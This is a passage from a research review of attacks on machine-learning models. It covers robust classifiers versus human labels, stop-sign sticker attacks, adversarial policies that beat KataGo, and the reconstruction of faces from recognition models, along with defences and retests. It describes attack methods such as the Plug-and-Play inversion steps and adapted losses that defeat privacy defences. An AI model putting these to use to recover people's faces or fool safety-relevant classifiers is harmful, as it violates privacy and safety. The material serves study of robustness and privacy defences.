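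### Robust classifiers and human judgement

If adversarial training removes patterns that people can't see, we might expect a robust classifier to sort images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on four robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently, such as one that the first confidently called a lion and the second a race car. They made 1,008 of these images and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

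Each classifier agreed with people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers agreed with people no more often on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

The figures near 50% are less striking than they look, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them agreed with each person, so the average over the four had to be 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the rest, but none did.

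A second comparison avoids this problem. Reznik and colleagues showed the same images to 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making them. The classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people detectably more often. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the researchers chose images on which robust classifiers disagree.

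The result is consistent with the classifiers' robustness scores, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only very close to its training images, and most of the generated pictures probably lie far outside that range. Other studies have found that robust networks share some sensitivities with human vision, but resisting small changes is evidently not enough to make a network place the boundary between a lion and a race car where people do.

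### Stickers on a stop sign

Attackers outside the laboratory usually can't set the value of each pixel, because the classifier gets its images from a camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested whether an attack could still work under this constraint. They designed black and white stickers to put on a real stop sign so that a road-sign classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Their method searched for a pattern that worked across many images of the sign from different distances and angles, confined the pattern to a few rectangles, and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce.

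An attack using stickers on a road sign succeeded in every photograph taken under laboratory conditions and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The target was a small research classifier that received images already cropped to the sign. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the stickers would have fooled a self-driving car, which also has to find the sign, sees it in many successive frames, and may check it against a map.

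The stickers were also easy to see, and they changed some pixels by far more than 8/255. This supports the objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it, and the makers of phishing pages fooled a commercial detector with cropping and blurring. Zhang and colleagues describe a related objection, that many users care less about whether any harmful change exists than about how often a random change causes an error.

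Croce and colleagues reply that training against small changes has benefits beyond the test itself, including better resistance to some other kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues found support for this across 229 models. Adversarial training usually protected against random changes better than methods designed for that purpose, although those methods were more accurate on unaltered images. A strict numerical limit also makes it much easier for researchers to show that a defence has failed, as they did in 2018, because it defines what the attacker may do.

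Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but not against every kind. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Deliberate attacks of mixed kinds are even harder to withstand. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

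## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that stays open to attack

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is a good test of whether much more capable models are harder to fool than image classifiers, which make mistakes even on ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games using only legal moves.

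In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The program then searches by trying out promising moves and likely replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

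In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the program's creator explains how this search drives training. The network and search together play better than the network alone, so KataGo plays many games against itself and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose. This makes the next round of games stronger, and the cycle repeats.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

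Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker has black-box access to a copy of KataGo with fixed weights and can query its network about any position. They trained a second program, the adversary, as follows:

1. Start the adversary with random weights.
2. Have it play against the frozen copy. During its own search, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
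4. Once it wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule letting KataGo pass only when passing can't change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

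Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones join in a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even an amateur would see, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture.

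With 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Search can correct the network's mistake only if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly, but the decisive error may come many moves before the capture.

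The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary must therefore be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should win none. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. Other people have since used the method to beat several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

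### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

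*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by four of the same researchers and a new colleague, examined this patch and two other defences more thoroughly. It measured computing in GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 chip. In the table, an adversary's total GPU-days include the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defended network | Its training (GPU-days) | Adversary | Its training (GPU-days) | KataGo-style search (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
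|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | 21,681 | Original ring attack | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | New ring attack | 4,476 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | "Gift" attack | 1,865 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | Ring attack from the second row | 4,476 | 4,096 | 3% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | New ring attack | 3,671 | 4,096 | 75% |
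| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | Ninth-round adversary | 7,337 | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | Separately trained adversary | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 563 | Original ring attack | 2,223 | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer network | 563 | New ring attack | 2,632 | 65,536 | 78% |

A program wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so an attacker with enough compute to repeat the target's training can expect a win rate of about 50%. An attack reveals a weakness when it does as well with much less compute. The attacks on the transformer used a lot of compute relative to their target, because the transformer had little training, but the other attacks used between 5% and 26% of the compute used to train their targets.

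**Hand-made positions.** The developers kept adding positions as people found new versions of the ring. In February 2024 they added some from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary against the May network for only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computing used to train that network. The retrained adversary used a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

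In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. The mistake is hard to explain because the network already receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack becomes less effective when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 positions per move.

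Tseng and colleagues next alternated defence and attack for nine rounds, beginning with the unpatched 2022 network. In each round, they trained the network on 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network. The network quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, and in the last round it won about 97% of games against the eighth adversary at 300 visits. But the ninth adversary, which the network had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

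The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, where the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended network. So the nine rounds of training made the network harder to attack when it searched deeply, at least for a new adversary. The training also weakened its ordinary play somewhat, since the 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended version.

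The defence rounds took 282 GPU-days and the attack rounds 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to stop a known attack takes relatively little computing, but the defender must first find the attack. Tseng and colleagues ran short of computing power, and several of the middle adversaries were weak, so the later networks had less to learn from. Nine rounds were not enough, and the experiment doesn't show whether many more would be.

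KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, using only games it played against itself. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand.

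In one position, the transformer's error depended on a single stone. Black was winning on an 11 by 11 board, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

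### Why the patches did not generalise

Humans see all the ring attacks as the same trick, and anyone who can stop one can stop the others by capturing the stones inside. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and each variation defeated a network that had learned to handle the previous ones. Evidently the network had learned many examples of dangerous rings without learning the general rule.

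Wu's account in the interview fits this. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the four diagonal points the opponent holds, but this shortcut fails when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network applies what works for ordinary groups. Adding examples corrects most positions, but rings, eyes and captures can combine in so many ways that some will always be missing from the training data. Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved.

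Wang and colleagues found some sign of the weakness inside the network when they compared a ring position with one that differed by a single stone. A few channels (sets of related values) differed greatly at layer 26, but there was little difference one layer earlier. Training on hand-made positions changed the same channels, so the patch affected the relevant part of the network, but KataGo still misjudged other rings.

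With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so training doesn't correct it. They see a need for defences that generalise from a few attacks to the whole class, and for more diversity in training. To add diversity, they suggest faster ways of generating attacks and training methods that pit a program against a varied population of opponents. A third possibility is to keep updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, so the attacker would have no frozen copy to practise on.

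### Is Go a special case?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. All the affected programs whose training is public learned through self-play, which most other models don't use. The attacker can also play a huge number of games against an unchanging copy of the program, whereas the operator of an online service could limit or notice such practice.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should favour the defender. KataGo surpasses human level by much more than most models do at their tasks, and an adversary can only make legal moves. Training for Go is already a contest against an opponent, and playing well in the worst case doesn't in principle conflict with playing well on average. The defenders also knew exactly which attack to stop.

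These points are strong evidence against the idea that skill alone brings robustness, because KataGo had the skill and still lost to a player that a novice could beat. They are weaker evidence about how hard it would be to defend other kinds of model. If self-play caused the blind spot, a classifier trained on photographs has different blind spots and may need different remedies. Strength and robustness need not conflict in principle, but this has not yet been shown in practice, since the network that went through nine rounds became a weaker player. Secrecy and limits on practice would not have protected these programs, because Pelrine needed only game records, and people beat FineArt with a method first discovered on KataGo.

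### KataGo since 2024

KataGo is still in training. Its public run began in November 2020, and 1,376 people have contributed games, according to its training site. In May 2024 the project began releasing larger networks than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked. The researchers didn't test these larger networks because their software didn't support them.

KataGo moved to transformers in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports much stronger play at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those claims concern ordinary games. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect the architecture alone to remove the weakness, although it tested a different network. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a mix of convolution and transformer layers as a defence. This design did better on a set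 of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some of them. A fixed set of positions is also an easier test than an adversary trained against the network itself, and nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2026 networks against such an adversary.

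## Reconstructing faces from recognition models, and the cost of preventing it

Like other image classifiers, a face recogniser can name the wrong person when someone alters the photograph slightly. An attacker can also use its weights to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Researchers usually study these two weaknesses separately, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that several defences against reconstruction make a recogniser easier to fool.

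### Why pixel search failed on deep networks

The 2015 face attack adjusted every pixel of an image to raise the score for a chosen name. It recovered small grey faces from simple networks. On deep networks trained on colour photographs, the same search tends to produce an image that the network confidently assigns to the right person but that doesn't look like anyone. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that natural images are only a tiny fraction of all possible images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost any choice of those numbers gives noise.

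The search works much like the gradient attacks on image classifiers, but with no limit on the size of the change. It therefore finds the same kind of pattern, one that raises the score but means nothing to a person.

### Searching a generator's faces

In 2019, Zhang, Jia and colleagues got round this problem in *The Secret Revealer* by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator is one of two networks trained against each other in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, while the other network is trained to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. After training on enough public photographs of faces, the generator produces a plausible face from almost any latent vector.

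The attacker then looks for the latent vector whose face the recogniser assigns to the chosen person:

z* = argmin over z of [ L(f(G(z)), y) + λ · R(z) ]

Here z is the latent vector, G(z) is the face the generator makes from it, f is the recogniser, y is the chosen person, and L is the loss, which is low when the recogniser gives y a high score. The optional term R penalises latent vectors that produce unnatural pictures, and λ sets its weight. The public photographs need not include anyone the recogniser was trained to identify.

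To improve the latent vector, the attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and passes this gradient back through the generator. Peng and colleagues show that this step filters the gradient. Suppose a generator has a single latent number, which lightens pixels 1 and 2 by the same amount and doesn't affect pixel 3. Lightening pixel 1 by one unit would raise the recogniser's score by 0.9, lightening pixel 2 would lower it by 0.7, and lightening pixel 3 would raise it by 0.4. An attacker searching over pixels directly would lighten pixels 1 and 3 and darken pixel 2. The generator can only lighten pixels 1 and 2 together, which raises the score by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 per unit, so the attacker raises the latent number slightly. A real generator is limited to changes such as a wider nose or darker hair, and this removes most of the noise in the pixel gradient.

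The pixel gradients of ordinary recognisers contain a lot of noise. Peng and colleagues found that these gradients pointed only slightly more towards changes the generator could make than random directions would. When they trained models whose gradients lined up better with natural images, those models were easier to invert.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, also used the method on models trained on chest X-rays, with a generator trained on similar public images.

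### The Plug-and-Play attack

Early versions required the attacker to train a generator suited to each target, which took time and computing power. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues removed this requirement in *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), which uses a generator that anyone can download. Most later studies of defences use their attack as the standard test. It has three stages:

1. Sample many latent vectors, turn each into a face, and keep those that the recogniser scores highest for the chosen person.
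2. Improve each of these vectors by gradient descent, typically in 50 steps.
3. Test the finished faces under random changes, such as cropping, and keep the ones whose scores hold up.

The random changes guard against meaningless patterns, because cropping an image often breaks a pattern that depends on exact pixel values but usually preserves a real likeness.

The attack needs white-box access because the gradient has to pass through the recogniser. An attacker could get this access by downloading the weights, if a company has published them, or by copying them from a device or app that contains the recogniser.

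To test whether the attack worked, researchers train a separate classifier on photographs of the same people and use it to identify each reconstructed face. They don't rely on the recogniser's own score because the attack was designed to raise it. The reconstruction rate is the share of faces for which the classifier's top prediction is the chosen person. A second measure uses FaceNet, a network that converts a face into a list of numbers so that similar faces get similar lists. The measure is the distance between the list for the reconstruction and the list for the nearest training photograph of that person.

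Attacks are usually tested on FaceScrub, which has photographs of 530 celebrities, and on the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA, another celebrity collection. Guessing would give a reconstruction rate of about 0.2% on FaceScrub. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) report that the Plug-and-Play attack reached 88.2% on FaceScrub and 49.7% on CelebA against an ordinary ResNet-152, a deep image classifier. IF-GMI, a newer attack that also adjusts values inside the generator, reached 98.7% and 79.3%.

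### What the defences were meant to do

Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that standard differential privacy does little to prevent face reconstruction. It limits the influence of each photograph, but a recognition model learns a face from dozens of them. A developer could instead protect all of a person's photographs together, but the model would then have to behave almost the same whether or not it had trained on that person, so it couldn't recognise them.

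Researchers have therefore designed defences specifically against this attack. Some try to reduce the information that passes from the photograph to the network's internal representation, the values it calculates on the way to an answer. MID adds a training penalty that grows with the amount of information the representation carries about the photograph. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the photograph and the representation, but rewards dependence between the representation and the person's name to keep the network accurate.

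Another approach limits how much the network learns from the private photographs. TL-DMI starts with a network trained on public images, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on the private data. MIDRE blanks out random parts of the private photographs during training, so the training images seldom show a complete face.

Other defences interfere with the gradients that the attacker follows. NegLS trains the recogniser to be overconfident, so its gradients are a poor guide to which changes would help the attack. RoLSS removes a shortcut near the end of the network that gradients normally flow through easily, and a variant, RoLSS-SSF, weakens the shortcut instead. Trap-MID trains the recogniser to respond to a hidden trigger pattern, in the hope that the attack will reconstruct the trigger instead of the face.

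### Is memorisation the cause?

Many of these defences rest on the idea that a model exposes faces because it keeps too much information about its training photographs. Torp and colleagues tested this idea in three ways.

They first measured the dependence that BiDO is supposed to reduce. At each of four points in the network, it was about 72 on their scale for the ordinary ResNet-152 and about 74 for the BiDO version, so BiDO hadn't reduced it. Different settings brought the first three values down to between 1 and 9, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% for standard BiDO. The fourth value, at the point nearest the network's output, stayed at about 72, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if a defence reduced dependence throughout the network.

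Next, they shuffled the names in the training data so that each name covered photographs of unrelated people. With no pattern to learn, the network had to memorise, and it gave the assigned name for 99.6% of its training photographs but only 0.1% of new ones. The attack failed against this network, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.25, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary network. The usual reconstruction rate is meaningless here because each name covers several people.

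That also limits what the experiment proves. The attack searches for one face that fits a name, and after the shuffling there was no such face to find. An attack that looks for individual training photographs might still recover some from such a network.

In the third experiment, Torp and colleagues found the pixel positions that were most useful for telling people apart and deleted the other 97.8% from every photograph before training, leaving about 1,100 of the 50,176 pixels. The new network was 91.0% accurate, and the attack reconstructed 59.2% of faces from it. That was only slightly less than the 63.4% it reconstructed from an ordinary network whose training they had stopped early to give it a similar accuracy, 91.7%.

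Under some mathematical privacy guarantees, the deleted pixels would have counted as perfectly safe. Those guarantees cover only unbiased estimates, so they don't apply to an attacker who starts with assumptions about what faces look like. The generator supplies those assumptions. Neighbouring pixels in a face are also closely related, so 1,100 well-chosen ones can reveal a great deal about the rest. The network learned to tell people apart without seeing 97.8% of the pixels.

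### Privacy from features people can't see

Torp and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the non-robust features that image classifiers use. If a recogniser distinguishes Anna from Ben by the shape of the jaw, adjusting a generated face to raise its score for Anna will make its jaw resemble hers. If the recogniser relies on a faint texture instead, raising the score reveals nothing a person would recognise, and the generator may be unable to produce that texture anyway. On this account, a defence that shifts a model towards non-robust features protects the faces but makes the model easier to fool.

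They tested this by running AutoAttack on both defended and ordinary models. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was zero or almost zero for every model, so they used much smaller limits. The table shows percentages for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Reconstruction rate | Robust accuracy at 0.0025 | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
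| Ordinary | 95.8 | 88.2 | 12.2 | 89.9 |
| BiDO | 92.8 | 78.0 | 12.1 | 84.7 |
| MID | 95.0 | 39.1 | 0.6 | 77.0 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NegLS | 90.6 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 76.9 |

Among the ordinary model, BiDO, MID and TL-DMI, models with lower reconstruction rates also had lower robust accuracy. Torp and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the reconstruction rate from accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy at three small limits. It accounted for about 95% of the variation between models (R² ≈ 0.95), and accuracy on unaltered images added almost nothing to the prediction. As the researchers had expected, NegLS and the other defences that interfere with gradients didn't fit the pattern.

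The fit is less impressive than 0.95 suggests, because the formula has four predictors and was fitted to only 18 models. The estimated trade-off between privacy and robust accuracy is also very uncertain. At a limit of 0.0005, lowering the reconstruction rate by one percentage point was associated with a loss of 5.4 points of robust accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 58.3.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the features deliberately. Ordinary adversarial training alters a photograph of Anna until the model says "Ben", then trains the model to say "Anna" anyway. Torp and colleagues reversed this and trained the model to say "Ben":

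min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(x, y; θ) + λ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y′; θ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the photograph x with its correct name y. The second finds a tiny change δ that makes the model classify the photograph as another person, y′, and trains the model to give that person's name. The changed photograph still looks like Anna, so the model can lower the second term only by giving weight to the tiny change. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

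The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, choosing five at random for the reversed training. The reconstruction rate averaged 84% for the ordinary networks and 6.5% for those with reversed training. In the main comparison, a network with reversed training kept 93.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs, better than TL-DMI or NegLS.

Its robust accuracy was zero at a limit of 0.0005 and 11.9% at 0.00001. A standard image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so an attacker couldn't save a change within even the largest of these small limits. The small limits help detect which features a model relies on, but they don't measure the practical danger. At the standard limit, the ordinary recogniser already had zero robust accuracy, so the trade-off matters most to a developer who wants a recogniser that resists both attacks.

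The random assignment is strong evidence that reversed training reduced reconstruction, but weaker evidence of how it did so. The training might have made the search harder without removing the likeness from the model.

### The October retest

Defences against adversarial examples had often seemed to work because they hid the gradient from a fixed attack. In October 2026, the same three researchers asked whether defences against reconstruction had seemed to work for a similar reason. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) retested 13 kinds of model. Nine used a defence against reconstruction, counting reversed training as a defence. The other four were an ordinary model, two models with adversarial training, and one trained with MixUp, a common technique that blends pairs of training images to improve accuracy.

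They made two simple changes to the Plug-and-Play attack. They increased its step size tenfold, which can carry the search past a poor solution where smaller steps would get stuck, and they replaced its loss with each of two alternatives.

One alternative was the ordinary classification loss, whose known weakness is that its gradient shrinks as the recogniser becomes confident. If the recogniser gives the chosen person a probability p, the gradient for that person's score is p − 1. At p = 0.999 this is −0.001, so the search almost stops. The other borrowed an idea from NegLS and used a target slightly above 1. With 530 people and the researchers' settings, the gradient becomes about p − 1.05. At p = 0.999 this is −0.051, about 50 times as large, so the search keeps improving the face.

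The next table gives reconstruction rates, in percent, for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The "best attack" column gives the highest rate among the standard attack and the two adapted ones. The last column gives the standard attack's rate when its images are tested with a second, adversarially trained evaluator. Some figures differ from those above because the researchers retrained several models and attacked 100 people instead of all 530.

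| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Standard attack | Best attack | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3 | 82.3 | 96.9 | 46.3 |
| MID | 95.0 | 39.1 | 59.0 | 21.9 |
| BiDO | 92.0 | 75.4 | 87.6 | 49.4 |
| TL-DMI | 89.1 | 15.1 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| MIDRE | 94.1 | 45.6 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| NegLS | 91.1 | 10.5 | 69.2 | 6.9 |
| RoLSS | 88.6 | 47.4 | 63.1 | 47.0 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
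| Trap-MID | 92.6 | 40.1 | 87.3 | 23.2 |
| MixUp | 97.1 | 48.8 | 90.6 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.01 | 92.8 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.031 | 89.1 | 43.0 | 63.2 | 90.1 |
| Reversed adversarial training | 94.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

NegLS had looked like one of the best defences, but the reconstruction rate against it rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Its designers had tested it against a larger step size and the ordinary classification loss separately, but not together. The reconstruction rate against Trap-MID ended up higher than the standard attack's rate on an undefended model.

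Some defences still worked. TL-DMI roughly halved the reconstruction rate compared with the ordinary model, and on CelebA the rate for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF had much lower rates there, at 7.2% and 4.5%, but these models had less to leak because they often failed to recognise people. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs was only 53.7% and 42.8%, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary model. The two changes improved IF-GMI less, although NegLS again leaked considerably more.

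Reversed training was hardly affected on either dataset, which supports the view that it removes the likeness rather than just hiding it. But the two changes were generic and weren't designed to defeat reversed training. Smith and colleagues regard reversed training as a way to study the trade-off, not as a practical defence, because it deliberately gives up robustness.

### Does the trade-off hold more widely?

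Smith and colleagues then tested the formula that predicts leakage from robustness on 32 models not used in the original fit, including those with NegLS, Trap-MID, MixUp and adversarial training. With the published coefficients, R² fell from 0.952 to 0.317. They also refitted the formula to 16 models, covering only ordinary training, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, and tested it on the same 32 models under different conditions.

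| Formula | Attack | Evaluator | R² on the 32 models | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published coefficients | Standard | Ordinary | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| Refitted | Standard | Ordinary | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Refitted | Best attack | Ordinary | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Refitted | Standard | Robust | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Refitted | Best attack | Robust | 0.740 | 15.6 |

The better attacks explain only part of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740. Refitting alone accounts for about two thirds of it, and changing the evaluator helped more than changing the attack. But changing both nearly halved the typical error, from 28.1 points to 15.6, on models the formula had not been fitted to. So the link between robustness and reconstruction probably extends beyond the three original defences.

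A developer could use robustness as a rough warning of leakage, but not to calculate how much robustness they would lose for a given gain in privacy. In the July formula, higher robust accuracy at the smallest limit went with more leakage, while in all four refitted versions it went with less. The measures of robustness are closely related, so weight can shift from one to another in the formula without changing its predictions much. The retest was also not independent, because the same laboratory ran it and reused many of the trained models from the July study.

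Gradients may explain the link. An adversarially trained recogniser has gradients that visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, and a generator can make changes of this kind. On the alignment measure that Peng and colleagues introduced, which runs from 0 to 1, the ordinary FaceScrub model scored 0.14 and the two adversarially trained ones about 0.4. But alignment predicted leakage poorly, with an R² of 0.085 on the 32 models. Trap-MID had the lowest alignment, 0.01, yet an adapted attack reconstructed 87.3% of its faces. The measure depends on the route a particular attack takes, so a model can score low and still leak faces to a different attack.

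### The evaluator changes the answer

Whether adversarial training exposes faces depends on which evaluator is used to recognise the reconstructions. For the model adversarially trained with a limit of 0.031, the ordinary evaluator recognised 43.0% of the standard attack's images and the robust evaluator recognised 90.1%. For the ordinary model, the ordinary evaluator recognised 82.3% and the robust evaluator 46.3%. A difference in general ability can't explain this, because the two evaluators were almost equally accurate at identifying people in real photographs (96.9% for the ordinary evaluator and 93.3% for the robust one).

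Each evaluator seems to do best on images from a model that relies on the same kind of features. An ordinary evaluator may respond to faint patterns from the target model that a person wouldn't notice, and may miss visible facial structure that a robust evaluator detects. The ranking by FaceNet distance depends on the attack. Under the standard attack, images from the model with the smaller limit were closer to the real photographs than those from the ordinary model (0.76 against 0.81), but under the best attack the ordinary model's were closer (0.71 against 0.76).

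All of these measures are automatic, but the harm depends largely on whether a person would recognise the face. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. The robust evaluator is not a safe substitute for human judgement, because robust classifiers often sort unusual images differently from people. Testing whether people who know the targets can identify them would be more informative than using another classifier.

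### How much of the face comes from the generator?

The attack produces a new picture of a person, which may not look like any training photograph. *Plug & Play Attacks* compares the attacker to a police artist who draws a face from a description. The recogniser provides the description, and the generator fills in the rest, such as skin texture, lighting and background, so realistic detail is weak evidence of what leaked.

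The identity has to come from the recogniser, because the generator's training photographs, a public collection called FFHQ, include none of the people in FaceScrub or CelebA. Without the recogniser, the attacker would have to guess which of the generator's faces to choose, and would be right about once in 530 attempts.

But picking one person out of 530 doesn't require a detailed likeness. Ten yes-or-no facts are enough in principle, because they can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, people, and sex, approximate age, hair colour and face shape provide several of them. For a city of eight million, it takes about 23. A reconstruction rate of 90% therefore shows that the image is closer to the right celebrity than to the other 529, but not that a stranger could use it to find someone in the street. The deleted-pixel experiment is consistent with this, because a small part of each photograph was enough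 for a high score.

The objection that statistical inference isn't a breach of privacy is weaker here than for warfarin, where patients outside the study were almost as exposed as those in it. A recogniser has a score for Anna only because someone trained it on photographs of Anna, so the reconstructed face comes from her own data. The harm depends on what else is public. An attacker who wants a celebrity's face could search for a photograph instead. The risk is greater for a recogniser that controls entry to a clinic and labels people by number, because the reconstructed faces could show who attends.

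### Attacks without the weights

Keeping the weights secret rules out the Plug-and-Play attack, but other attacks need only queries. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested two of them on FaceScrub photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. RL-MIA searches the generator's latent space by trial and error, using confidence scores to learn which moves help.

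BREP-MI uses only the name that the recogniser returns. It starts from a face that the recogniser identifies as the target person and tries nearby latent vectors in all directions. It moves away from those that change the name, then repeats the search over a wider area. This takes it towards the middle of the region that the recogniser assigns to that person, where the most typical faces should be.

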